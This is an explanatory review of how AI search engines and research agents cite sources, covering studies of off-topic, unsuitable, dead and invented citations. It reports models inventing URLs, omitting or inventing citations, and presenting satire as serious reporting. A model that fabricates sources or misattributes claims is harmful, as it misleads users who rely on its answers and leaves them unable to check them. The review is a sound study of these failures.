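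Nomad checks its citations after it has written the report. For each sentence, software retrieves the most similar passages from the stored evidence, and a language model adds missing citations or removes wrong ones. The model can also make small changes to the sentence. If it finds no relevant source, it leaves the claim uncited. Jia and colleagues added this step because the model still omitted or invented citations when writing from very long inputs. Because the software retrieves passages by similarity, it may rank one about the wrong year first.

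Nomad can also leave out a number. The plan for the health-worker report included a chart comparing how easily AI could automate jobs in different sectors, but the system dropped the chart because it had too few explicit values to plot.

### Figures without a traceable origin

All these methods stop once they find the claim on a suitable page. To find out where the page got the claim, a reader has to follow the page's sources back to a survey, a dataset or a calculation. This can fail because the page names no source, or because the source it names doesn't contain the figure.

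The bicycle shop in Port Ellery might have copied its 34% figure from a local blog, and the blog might cite the shop. An answer that cited both would appear to have two pieces of evidence when it had none. In a system with several agents, one agent can pass an unsupported figure to another in much the same way.

After finding the World Bank's figure of 3.4 additional jobs, Nomad searched for the source behind it. The published summary of the run does not report what the search found, and the final list of evidence still cites only the World Bank. The figure may be sound, but a reader needs the original analysis to know which countries and years it covers.

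A figure that can't be traced is not necessarily made up. *Beyond fabrication* could not find six numbers in the agents' files. Some came from earlier research, and others seemed to be calculations that the agent had never saved. Some had no likely source, but the paper did not classify any of the six as fabricated.

But a reader can't judge how good the figure is without knowing where it came from. *When fluency outpaces provenance* recommends considering a source's study design, date, population and institutional authority before relying on it for health decisions. The shop's page gives none of this information about the 34%. A reader can confirm that the number is on the page but can't tell whether anyone counted the cyclists, or who did so and when.

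## Cited pages on the wrong subject or of the wrong kind

A citation can fail even if the model read the page correctly, because the engine chose the wrong page. The page may be about another subject, or it may be a kind of page that nobody should rely on for the claim, like the bicycle shop's page.

### Five kinds of wrong page

Suppose again that an answer gives the share of adults in Port Ellery who cycled to work every week in 2024. The link beside it could lead to any of these pages:

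| Kind of wrong page | Example | Where the process probably went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another entity with a similar name | A report on cycling in the other Port Ellery | Search: the query left out the country |
| The right entity, but another event or period | The city's 2023 survey | Search, if the query left out the year, or citation assignment, if software matched the texts by similarity |
| A home page or topic page | The front page of the newspaper that reported the survey | Citation assignment: the model had the publisher's name but not the article's address |
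| A copy of the original | The newspaper's article, republished on a news portal | Search: the index held only the copy, or ranked it higher |
| An unsuitable kind of page | The bicycle shop's sales page | Selection: the shop ranked above the city |

The first two are off-topic citations. A model that reads carefully can still reject an off-topic page, so citing one usually involves a second mistake after the search. Onweller and colleagues' relevance test did not separate wrong names from wrong dates, so it doesn't show which is more common.

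Citing a newspaper's home page is a less obvious failure because the publisher is right. The page may have carried the story when the engine stored its copy. By the time a reader clicks, the newspaper has probably replaced the story with other news, and the reader has to search for the article.

A republished copy usually contains the claim, so it counts as a supporting source. But the original publisher loses the credit and the visit, and the reader may miss a later correction if nobody updates the copy.

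### An early test with news articles

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, found several of these failures when it tested eight engines in February 2025. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers took excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked each engine for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

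The engines answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to The Decoder. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. GovTech reports that ChatGPT Search was wrong on 134 of its 200 queries. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 excerpts.

Some engines identified the article but linked to another page. Grok 2 often linked to the publisher's home page, while many of the links from Grok 3 and Gemini led to error pages. Perplexity Pro cited republished copies for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* excerpts, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper.

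*USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects pages for it, but ChatGPT still used one of the newspaper's articles, citing a copy on Yahoo News instead. Allowing access did not guarantee a good citation either. The *San Francisco Chronicle* allowed OpenAI's search crawler, and its owner had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the ten excerpts from the newspaper.

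These error rates are now mainly of historical interest. The engines have changed, and the researchers ran each query only once. People also rarely paste in a passage and ask where it came from. They usually ask a question, and the engine can choose among many pages instead of having to find one particular article.

### Journalists' ratings of news answers

A larger study later in 2025, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, used questions that people had actually asked about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. In May and June, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

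At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers, and 31% had a significant sourcing problem. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The average for the three assistants other than Gemini was about 18%. Sourcing problems included missing sources and claims that the cited page did not support, so the study does not show how often the page itself was the wrong one.

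Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini attributed part of its answer to a Radio France segment but linked to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. Even a correct link would have led to an unsuitable source, because the segment was satire, which Gemini presented as a serious report.

The wording of the questions may have contributed. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own material where possible, and Radio France's material included comedy. Most users would not make such a request, so they may see different results.

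The BBC had run a similar study a few months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers given to the BBC with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from the German international broadcaster DW, the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No new international round seems to have appeared. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still relied on the October 2025 figures.

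### CiteTrace and its three scores

*Verified Misguidance* offers more recent and much more detailed evidence about unsuitable sources. The researchers use the term in the title for citations that mislead even though the page is real and the link works. Their dataset, CiteTrace, starts with 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They took 400 questions from each of 28 communities, which cover subjects such as medicine, law, programming and cooking.

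Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, the researchers put every question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The 112,000 answers contained about 1.27 million citations. The researchers could download the cited page for 63% of the citations, which left 761,495 to score after they removed unusable text.

An LLM judge classified the questions, pages and citing sentences. Each citation then received three scores from 1 to 5, with 1 or 2 counting as a failure:

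- Fidelity: does the page support the sentence? This score uses the five grades described earlier, and 30.6% of citations failed.
- Suitability: is this kind of publisher credible on this subject? Here 27.1% failed.
- Purpose: does the reason the page exists fit what the user wants to know? A promotional page scores 1 for a factual question, for example, but 3 for a comparison of products. Only 5.1% failed.

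The suitability score comes from a fixed table. These are six of its ten rows:

| Subject of the page | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Law | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Programming and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Shopping and travel | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
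| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

When a user asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku 4.5 cited a fitness app's blog that contained a sentence from its answer almost word for word. The citation scored 5 for fidelity and 1 for suitability.

Blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of the citations and companies 21.1%. Official bodies and research papers together supplied 26.3%. Of the citations to pages on medicine, law and finance, 38.3% failed on suitability, compared with 21.1% for other subjects.

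Part of that gap comes from the table, which has no score below 3 for shopping, everyday life or social and professional matters, so a citation to a page on those subjects cannot fail. Leaving those subjects out raises the 21.1% to about 31%. Medicine, law and finance still do worse, but by much less than in the headline comparison.

The low failure rate for purpose may also understate the problem. The judge classed only 2.5% of the cited pages as promotional, although 21.1% came from companies. Even if every promotional page came from a company, the judge gave nearly nine in ten company pages another purpose, usually to inform or instruct. A company's health guide can inform readers and still steer them towards its product.

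CiteTrace cannot show how often cited pages are off-topic, because its lowest fidelity grade, "fabricated", covers both pages on a different topic and pages on the right topic that lack the claim. In total, 24.5% of citations received this grade, including some for true claims. For example, Grok correctly described the layers of an image-recognition model called YOLO but cited a tutorial that did not contain those details.

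The failure rates may not apply to ordinary questions, because the researchers chose communities where companies have a reason to slant information, which probably increased the share of unsuitable pages. The true rates could also be higher or lower than reported, because some cited pages could not be downloaded. The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds because many of these pages were on forums and blogs. But about a quarter of the missing citations led to PDFs and similar files, often from official bodies and other researchers, and leaving those out makes the sources look less suitable than they are.

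### The trade-off between fidelity and suitability

The models whose cited pages most often supported their sentences tended to cite less suitable pages. The table lists the ten models from the lowest fidelity failure rate to the highest.

| Model | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Citations to official bodies | Citations to blogs and social media | Answers with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
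| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 11.8% | 34.5% | 89.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 13.3% | 36.2% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.3% | 32.9% | 94.0% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% | 19.8% | 26.7% | 95.0% |
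| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 41.8% | 5.3% | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.2% | 31.2% | 13.0% | 89.7% |

GPT-5 mostly avoided blogs and cited official bodies far more often than the other models did, but 42.3% of its citations failed on fidelity. Only 12.3% of Claude Haiku's citations failed on fidelity, but almost a third of all its citations led to blogs or social media.

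The pattern depends on OpenAI and xAI, the only providers whose models combine high fidelity failure with better sources. Among the six models from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, fidelity failures range from 12% to 34%, while suitability failures stay between 30% and 33.5%. With so few independent providers, the pattern could be a coincidence of how those two companies built their products, so it does not show that an engine has to give up one quality to improve the other.

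If the trade-off is real, one plausible reason is that a blog often answers a question in a sentence that a model can easily repeat, while an official page may present only tables or legal text. In a related example from CiteTrace, a user asked about the claim that 99% of people infected with Covid-19 have no significant illness. GPT-5 replied that about 99.4% "did not die" and cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The judge gave this the lowest fidelity score because the page did not contain the 99.4% figure.

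But the page estimates 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, so about 99.4% of those infected survived. By Rashkin and colleagues' test, a simple calculation like this can count as support. GPT-5 should have shown the calculation, but calling the figure "fabricated" is too harsh. If the judge often gave calculated figures that label, it would have penalised models for citing official statistics and exaggerated the trade-off.

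The method for extracting the text to be scored also varied by provider. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers took the last two sentences before a citation marker, which could include one that the link was not meant to cover. For Anthropic, they list a field called "cited_text", which in Anthropic's format holds the quotation from the web page, although they describe the text they scored as part of the answer. If they scored the quotation, they compared the page with its own words, which would make Claude's fidelity look better than it was.

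The extraction method cannot explain all the differences. The two Perplexity models used the same method, but the one with reasoning had a fidelity failure rate of 18.0%, compared with 34.1% for the other. Their suitability failure rates were nearly the same.

### How many answers contain a failure

*Verified Misguidance* gives two figures for the share of users who encounter at least one misleading citation: up to 96% in the abstract and up to 90% in the introduction. The detailed results support the higher figure, but as a share of answers rather than users. For Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, 96.1% of answers had at least one citation that failed on fidelity, suitability or purpose. Three other models also exceeded 90%, and Claude Haiku had the lowest rate, at 71.3%.

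These shares depend heavily on how many citations an answer contains. The two Claude models have similar failure rates per citation, but Sonnet averaged 12.7 scored citations per answer and Haiku 5.3, so each Sonnet answer had more chances to include a failed citation. An answer with one weak source among a dozen good ones counts the same as an answer with only weak sources.

### Whether the three failures are independent

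If failing on one score made no difference to the chance of failing on another, the share of citations failing on all three would be the product of the separate rates:

0.306 × 0.271 × 0.051 ≈ 0.0042, or 0.42%

The observed share was also 0.42%, or 3,174 citations. The researchers conclude that the three failures are statistically independent.

But independence also requires each pair of failures to overlap as often as chance predicts. The paper reports that 22.2% of citations failed only on fidelity, 19.8% only on suitability and 2.2% only on purpose. Together with the overall rates, these figures are enough to work out the overlaps:

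| Failures on the same citation | Expected if independent | Calculated from the results |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity and suitability | 8.3% | 6.6% |
| Fidelity and purpose | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Suitability and purpose | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| All three | 0.42% | 0.42% |

Fidelity and suitability fail together less often than expected by chance, which fits the trade-off, while fidelity and purpose fail together more often than expected. These differences happen to cancel out in the three-way figure, so its exact match with the figure expected by chance does not show that the failures are independent.

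The results still indicate that the scores detect different problems. By the same calculation, about 53% of citations failed on at least one score. A checker that tested only fidelity would have missed more than 40% of those citations.

### Provider, search index and model

The researchers attribute 88% of the variance in fidelity, and 96% in both suitability and purpose, to the provider. They suggest the provider's search system matters more than the capability of its models. If so, a provider could improve its sources most by changing what its search returns.

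The percentages are shares of the variation among the ten models' average scores, which leaves out the much larger variation among individual citations. Calculated from the paper's sums and standard deviations, the provider's share of all the variation is only about 7% for fidelity scores, 4% for suitability and 0.3% for purpose. The company that made an engine is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular link is good.

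If ten models had random average scores and were grouped into five arbitrary pairs, about 44% of the variance in those averages would still fall between the pairs. The observed figures are well above that, so the provider does seem to matter, but the comparison doesn't show why.

Each company's models used only that company's search tool, so "provider" combines the search index with the models' training, hidden instructions and citation format. It also includes the researchers' different ways of extracting text. Two Claude models might choose similar sources because they search the same index or because Anthropic trained them in similar ways. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that they cannot separate retrieval from generation with their data.

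Some results suggest that the model influences which pages an engine cites. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini used the same search tool, but 8.0% of GPT-5's citations failed on suitability, compared with 14.2% of GPT-5 mini's. GPT-5 also cited official bodies more often and blogs less than half as often. It may have written better queries or chosen more carefully among the results.

A better experiment would give several models the same pages, then give one model pages from several indexes. The second part may be possible without help from the search companies, because OpenAI's models can use different indexes on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. If the same GPT model cited many more blogs on one cloud than on the other, the index would probably be the reason.

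### Who decides what is suitable

CiteTrace's researchers set the suitability scores and then asked 100 specialists, ten for each subject, to rate the same combinations. The specialists' average ratings always differed from the researchers' scores by less than two points. They matched most closely for medicine and law, and less so for shopping and everyday life, where expertise is harder to define.

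The specialists rated kinds of publisher, however, and individual pages vary widely in quality. A Wikipedia article on a disease, an anonymous forum post about it and a cardiologist's personal blog all get a 1, while a poor study in a peer-reviewed journal gets a 5. Preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, do not count as research.

The score also depends on the subject of the page rather than that of the question. Suppose someone asks whether ginger relieves nausea during pregnancy, and an engine cites a personal cooking blog. The page scores 1 if the judge classes it as medical and 4 if the judge classes it as everyday life, although the user needs medical evidence in either case.

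Forums can be the best source for some claims. They get the highest score for programming in the table, because other developers test the solutions and point out mistakes. A forum is also first-hand evidence of what owners of a car complain about, although it cannot show how common the fault is. The people who wrote CiteTrace's questions had chosen to ask a forum, yet a citation to a well-argued answer from Stack Exchange's law community would still have scored 1.

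A manufacturer's page is a good source for its product's dimensions or error codes, but not for whether the product is better than a competitor's. CiteTrace's suitability score is the same in both cases. Its purpose score takes the question into account, but one answer can contain both kinds of claim, so the page has to be judged separately for each claim.

The EBU wants AI companies and regulators to give trusted public broadcasters more prominence, which would benefit its own members. The Radio France case shows that a trusted broadcaster can still publish pages that are unsuitable for a serious question. Governments can restrict an outlet, but Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that chatbots were still using a restricted one in July. CiteTrace has no separate category for propaganda, so a signed and dated article from a state-controlled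 outlet could count as news.

Another possible test is whether a person or AI wrote the page. For *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Detection software classed about 16% of the distinct pages these engines cited as AI-generated, with the highest share for questions about the environment. But if a city used AI to draft an accurate summary of its own cycling survey, that summary would be a better source for the figure than a bicycle shop's page written by a person.

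## Sources that cannot be opened

When a link doesn't open, the reader can't tell whether the source was good, bad or made up, whereas a reader who opens the bicycle shop's sales page can at least see that it is a poor source.

### Four causes

| Cause | How it arises | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Invented URL | The model writes an address where no page has ever stood | "Page not found", or a browser error if the site doesn't exist either |
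| Dead URL | The owner deletes or moves the page, or the whole site closes | The same errors, or a page that loads normally with a notice that the content has gone |
| Gated page | The site asks for a payment or a login | The first few lines, then a form |
| Page open only to some visitors | The site treats visitors differently depending on their country, software or rate of requests | The full page, a block notice or a puzzle to prove they are human |

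Web addresses follow patterns, which makes them easy to invent. If the address of Port Ellery's 2023 survey ends in "travel-survey-2023", a model can write one ending in "2024" even if no such page exists. The risk is greatest when the model has no search results to copy from. Rao and colleagues report that in SourceCheckup's tests on medical questions, models without web access gave valid addresses only 40% to 70% of the time.

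A search tool supplies real addresses, but a model that generates the address text itself can still get it wrong. Rao and colleagues suspect that research agents sometimes blend the address patterns of several retrieved pages, though they could not inspect the products' internals to check.

Dead URLs come from ordinary changes to the web. The Pew Research Center study *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024) examined almost a million pages that had existed at some point between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 25% of the pages were gone, including 16% that were missing from sites that still worked and 9% whose entire site had disappeared. An engine can keep citing a missing page as long as its index holds an old copy.

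A server normally returns the status code 404 for a missing page, which software can read. Some sites instead send 200, the code for success, along with a notice that the content is gone. Web archivists call this a "soft 404". A program that reads only the code counts the page as live, although a person would see the problem. A site that redirects all its old addresses to its home page causes much the same error, but the reader gets no notice and may think the engine cited the wrong page.

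Social media posts often disappear while the site itself still works. OtterlyAI, which sells software for tracking citations in AI answers, classified 418,362 cited Reddit URLs by their content and found that 15.1% led to deleted, removed or restricted posts.

When a cited page is gated, the engine may have had access to more of it than the reader does. The reader can't tell from the link whether the engine had the full text through a deal with the publisher, or only the free opening lines or a search snippet.

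### What engine, reader and auditor can open

An answer engine, a reader and an auditor often get different results when they try to open the same cited page. An auditor here is a researcher who checks citations, usually with a program. The pages in this table are invented.

| Cited page | Engine | Reader | Auditor's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city's survey, on a site that admits search engines but blocks other programs | Full page | Full page | Code 403, "forbidden" |
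| A newspaper article that the publisher licenses to the engine | Full article | Opening lines and a subscription form | Often code 200, with the form as its text |
| A council report deleted last month | Stored copy | "Page not found" | Code 404 |
| A forum post that its author removed | Stored copy | "This post has been removed" | Code 200 |
| A chart that loads through JavaScript | Possibly an empty page | The chart | Depends on the program |

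When an auditor reports that a page "could not be opened", the cause may be the auditor's own program. In *GEO-Flag*, a study of web pages written to attract AI citations, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tried to download 13,985 pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries, and got usable text from 72%. Of the 3,890 failures, 53.5% were 403 replies, which mean that the server refused the request. Another 20.9% were from sites whose published rules for robots forbade the download or were unavailable, and 4.2% were due to logins or payments.

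Only 203 pages, or 1.5% of those the researchers tried to download, were missing or removed. Some of the 226 network failures may also have been dead sites, but counting all of them would raise the share to only about 3%. Counting every failed download as a dead link would raise it to 28%. The search systems returned these pages but did not necessarily cite them, so the exact shares may differ for citations.

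Blocking also changes which kinds of sources an auditor can see. In *Verified Misguidance*, forums and question-and-answer sites made up 16.6% of the cited sources but only 8.6% of those that could be downloaded, mainly because many of these sites use a security service that blocked the researchers' program.

Some failures come entirely from the auditor's software. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes a checking program that treated a written reference, with authors, title and page numbers, as a web address, tried to fetch it and recorded an error. Timeouts and limits on the number of requests caused other failures.

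The engine itself can fail to open or read a page. Tian and colleagues diagnosed cases in which an engine did not cite a page, and attributed 23.6% of them to problems with fetching or reading the page. A reader with an ordinary browser might have been able to open many of those pages.

### How Rao and colleagues sorted the failures

The most detailed survey of unreachable citations is the one by Rao and colleagues, from April 2026. Its main part covers ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had answered 100 research questions in Chinese and English for an existing benchmark. The researchers tested 23,269 addresses from these answers as follows:

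1. A program finds every web address in the text of the answer.
2. It sends each address a request for the status code alone, without the page. If the server does not accept that kind of request, the program asks for the whole page. The request carries the label of an ordinary browser, so that fewer sites block it.
3. The program reads the reply. A code in the 400s or 500s counts as a failure, as does a timeout or a failed connection. The exception is 403, which the researchers do not count as a failure.
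4. For each failure, the program asks the Wayback Machine whether it holds a copy of the page from any date.
5. If there is a copy, the address is dead. If there is none, it is invented.

Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of addresses failed, and the procedure classed 3% to 13% as invented. The table is sorted by the invented share, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| System | Addresses | Failed | Invented | Dead |
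|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o, search version | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, search version | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
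| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

Together, the two research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight systems that answer after a simpler search. But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses, so the combined figure mostly reflects Gemini's results. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight simpler systems. Both agents write long reports. Gemini's averaged 113 addresses each, about 21 of which failed.

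Dead and invented addresses suggest different faults. About two-thirds of the OpenAI agent's failed links had an archived copy, so those pages had once existed. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent was searching the web through a partly outdated index. None of the failed links from the other four OpenAI systems had an archived copy, which fits a model writing addresses that its search never returned.

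That pattern rests on only about 110 failed addresses across the four systems, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. If these had been ordinary dead pages, the archive would almost certainly have held some of them. The cause could still be technical, though. Some engines add a tracking tag to each link or send the reader through a temporary redirect address, so the archive might hold the page only under its plain address. *Verified Misguidance* removed tags and followed redirects before downloading anything, but Rao and colleagues do not mention doing so.

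All ten systems are now old. When Onweller and colleagues tested newer commercial models, at least 94% of each model's links worked, even with blocked pages counted as failures. Better models may explain part of the improvement. The checking tool may explain some of it too, because it could run JavaScript and retried failed requests up to five times. If the agents had used the same tool to read the web, few of the pages checked would have been ones they couldn't open.

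### Is the invented share a lower bound?

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as conservative lower bounds. The procedure misses some invented addresses. If a site returns code 200 for every address, or redirects unknown ones to its home page, an invented address there is counted as live. The archive may also hold a copy of an error page, in which case an invented address would be counted as dead.

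But gaps in the archive cause overcounting, since a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it counts as invented. The researchers acknowledge this in the same footnote where they call the rates lower bounds.

The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) gives an idea of how large the error could be. The archive's own staff looked up the Pew study's addresses, all of which had once led to real pages. In the full set of 5.4 million, 26% of the addresses were dead, and the Wayback Machine held copies of about 62% of those dead pages (16% of all addresses). In the general sample of about a million, 27% were dead, and it held copies of about 48% of those (13% of all addresses). Rao and colleagues' procedure would have classed the remaining dead pages, roughly four or five in ten, as invented.

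The same rates allow a rough correction to the survey. Of the addresses OpenAI's research agent cited, 6.6% were dead pages with an archived copy. If the archive holds 62% of dead pages, dead pages would make up 6.6 ÷ 0.62, or about 10.6%, of the agent's addresses. That is slightly more than the 10.1% that failed, so the agent may not have invented any addresses. The estimated invented share is also practically zero for the two Claude systems. For Gemini's research agent, it falls from 13.3% to about 10%, or to about 8% if the archive holds only 48% of dead pages.

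The correction assumes that the archive covers cited pages no better than the pages in the Pew samples. Search engines favour well-known pages, which the archive is more likely to have, so the correction may be too large. But the archive has also taken in recent data from Common Crawl, from which Pew drew its general sample. This makes its coverage of those pages look unusually good, so the correction may instead be too small. The figure for Gemini's agent remains high either way, but the 3% at the bottom of the published range could be due entirely to missing copies.

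The archive test is also becoming less reliable, because more sites are restricting the Wayback Machine. heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports that Nieman Lab, a journalism research centre, counted 382 news sites blocking the archive's crawlers by May 2026, over 50% more than in January. The Guardian lets the crawler in but excludes its articles from the service programs use to look up archived pages, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). Reddit announced in August 2025 that it would block the archive from copying posts and comments (Willison, 2025).

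The publishers fear that AI companies will collect their articles from the archive, though the Internet Archive quotes a journalist who found no publisher that could point to direct evidence of this. One result of this fear is that a news article deleted in 2027 may leave no trace that a program can find. If an engine cites that article, this procedure will wrongly report that the engine made up the address.

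### "Forbidden" replies

A server sends code 403 when it refuses a request. In a second part of the survey, which covered Gemini 2.5 Pro and two newer models, the share of addresses that returned a 403 ranged from 6.6% for Gemini to 17.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many of the 403 replies came from academic publishers such as ScienceDirect and Oxford University Press. Rao and colleagues did not count these replies as failures, reasoning that the sites were blocking a robot and the pages probably existed.

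To test this, they drew a sample of 600 addresses whose replies had been unclear, 383 of them with code 403, and opened each one in an automated browser. They report that 99.7% of the 403 addresses were not dead. The details are less reassuring:

| What the browser found at the 403 addresses | Share |
|---|---|
| The page's real content | 15.9% |
| A paywall, a block notice or a limit on requests | 83.8% |
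| An error, an empty page or no connection | 0.3% |

For most of these addresses, the audit showed that the site was running but not that the page existed. Many sites check who is making a request before they look for the page, so a made-up address at a publisher that blocks robots could return the same 403 reply as a real article. Leaving 403 replies out of the failures is still better than counting them all as dead, but some of them could come from invented addresses.

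The audit also doesn't show what readers would see. Some readers would get past a block meant for bots, and others would meet a paywall. An ordinary reader could probably read more than 15.9% but far fewer than 99.7% of these pages in full.

The main survey did count failed connections as failures, but in the same audit, about half of the 65 that the researchers retried in the browser were not dead. Of the 65, 21.5% opened normally and 30.8% led to a block or a paywall. Any such address without an archived copy would have counted as invented even though its site was working. Because there are errors in both directions, the published rates are better read as estimates than as lower bounds.

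### Differences between fields

The second part of the survey used 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Of the 168,021 addresses it covers, 8.2% failed. The failure rate was 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the three models, it ranged from 5.4% for business questions to 11.4% for theology questions.

| Field | All three | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
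|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 5.4% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| Architecture | 5.5% | 5.0% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| History | 8.3% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 10.8% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| Theology | 11.4% | 11.3% | 10.2% | 11.7% |

The share of sources that can't be opened often depends more on the product than on the field. In medicine, Claude's rate was more than three times Gemini's, although both answered the same questions. Rao and colleagues suggest that medical pages move or disappear as guidelines change, but that would affect all three products. Claude's search tool may have returned older pages, or more pages from sites that block automated requests with a code other than 403.

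These figures are weak evidence of how often models invent addresses, because the researchers took the addresses from the search tools' records, not from the written answers. For OpenAI and Anthropic, those records list what the search returned or the model consulted, including pages that the answer never cited. A model has little chance to make up an address in such a list, so the failures more likely come from dead pages in the search index and sites that did not respond properly to the checking program.

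The order of the fields also depends on whether a 403 error counts as a failure. Architecture had one of the lowest failure rates, but 21% to 25% of its addresses returned a 403, compared with 3% to 9% for law. If readers were also blocked from those pages, they would have far more trouble checking an answer about architecture than the table suggests.

GPT-5.1's overall failure rate depends on a similar decision about Reddit, which supplied 18.2% of its addresses. Reddit limits how quickly a program can make requests, so the researchers checked some of the Reddit addresses by hand, found that they opened, and counted every Reddit address as live. Counting every one as a failure would have raised GPT-5.1's rate from 8.5% to 26.7%. That would be much too high, but OtterlyAI's finding about removed posts suggests that some of the Reddit addresses should have counted as failures.

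### Link rot on the ordinary web

Links failed long before AI systems wrote them. The Pew study's best-known figure is that 38% of pages from 2013 had gone ten years later. That is a poor comparison for AI citations, because it covers a random selection of old pages, whether or not anyone still linked to them. Chapekis and colleagues also followed the links on existing pages, which is closer to what a reader does:

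| Links found on | Share broken in 2023 |
|---|---|
| News sites (links to other sites) | 5% |
| US government sites | 6% |
| Wikipedia pages (references) | 11% |

The failure rates in Rao and colleagues' main survey, 5% to 18%, range from about Pew's rate for news sites to well above its rate for Wikipedia. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies defined a failure. The Pew researchers counted a page as gone only if its site had disappeared from the internet's address system or the server sent one of nine specific codes. Other timeouts counted as working, as did 403 replies and soft 404s. Rao and colleagues counted timeouts and a wider range of codes as failures, so their method would have found more broken links on the same news pages.

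An answer engine should have fewer dead links than Wikipedia, because it chooses its links when it answers, while a Wikipedia reference may be 15 years old. If the engine had just read the live pages, almost none of its links should be dead that same day, so even 5% is a lot.

However, the survey tested links from answers that other researchers had collected earlier, and pages can disappear quickly. In Pew's 2023 sample, most of which was probably collected that spring, 8% of pages had gone by the autumn. Ordinary link rot could therefore account for much of the survey's share of dead links, though not for addresses that never existed.

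### A vendor's figure of 19.3%

OtterlyAI reports a higher rate than either study. It examined URLs that seven AI search products had cited in one month and found that 19.3% did not return a live page. The rate was 25.1% for ChatGPT, 23.9% for Google's AI Mode and 12.6% for AI Overviews. The company makes software to help businesses find dead citations, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

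Its definition of "not live" is also very broad:

- Missing pages (404, or the related code 410) make up 8.7% of all addresses.
- Hosts that its program couldn't reach make up 6.4%.
- Redirects make up 3.5%.
- Server errors account for the remaining 0.7% or so.

A redirect usually takes the reader to the page's new address, and the Pew study found that 32% of links on news sites redirected somewhere. An unreachable host may be dead, or it may be blocking OtterlyAI's checker. This uncertainty matters most for AI Mode, where unreachable hosts make up 17.7% of all addresses. OtterlyAI suggests that AI Mode still cites dead sites, but blocking would produce the same result.

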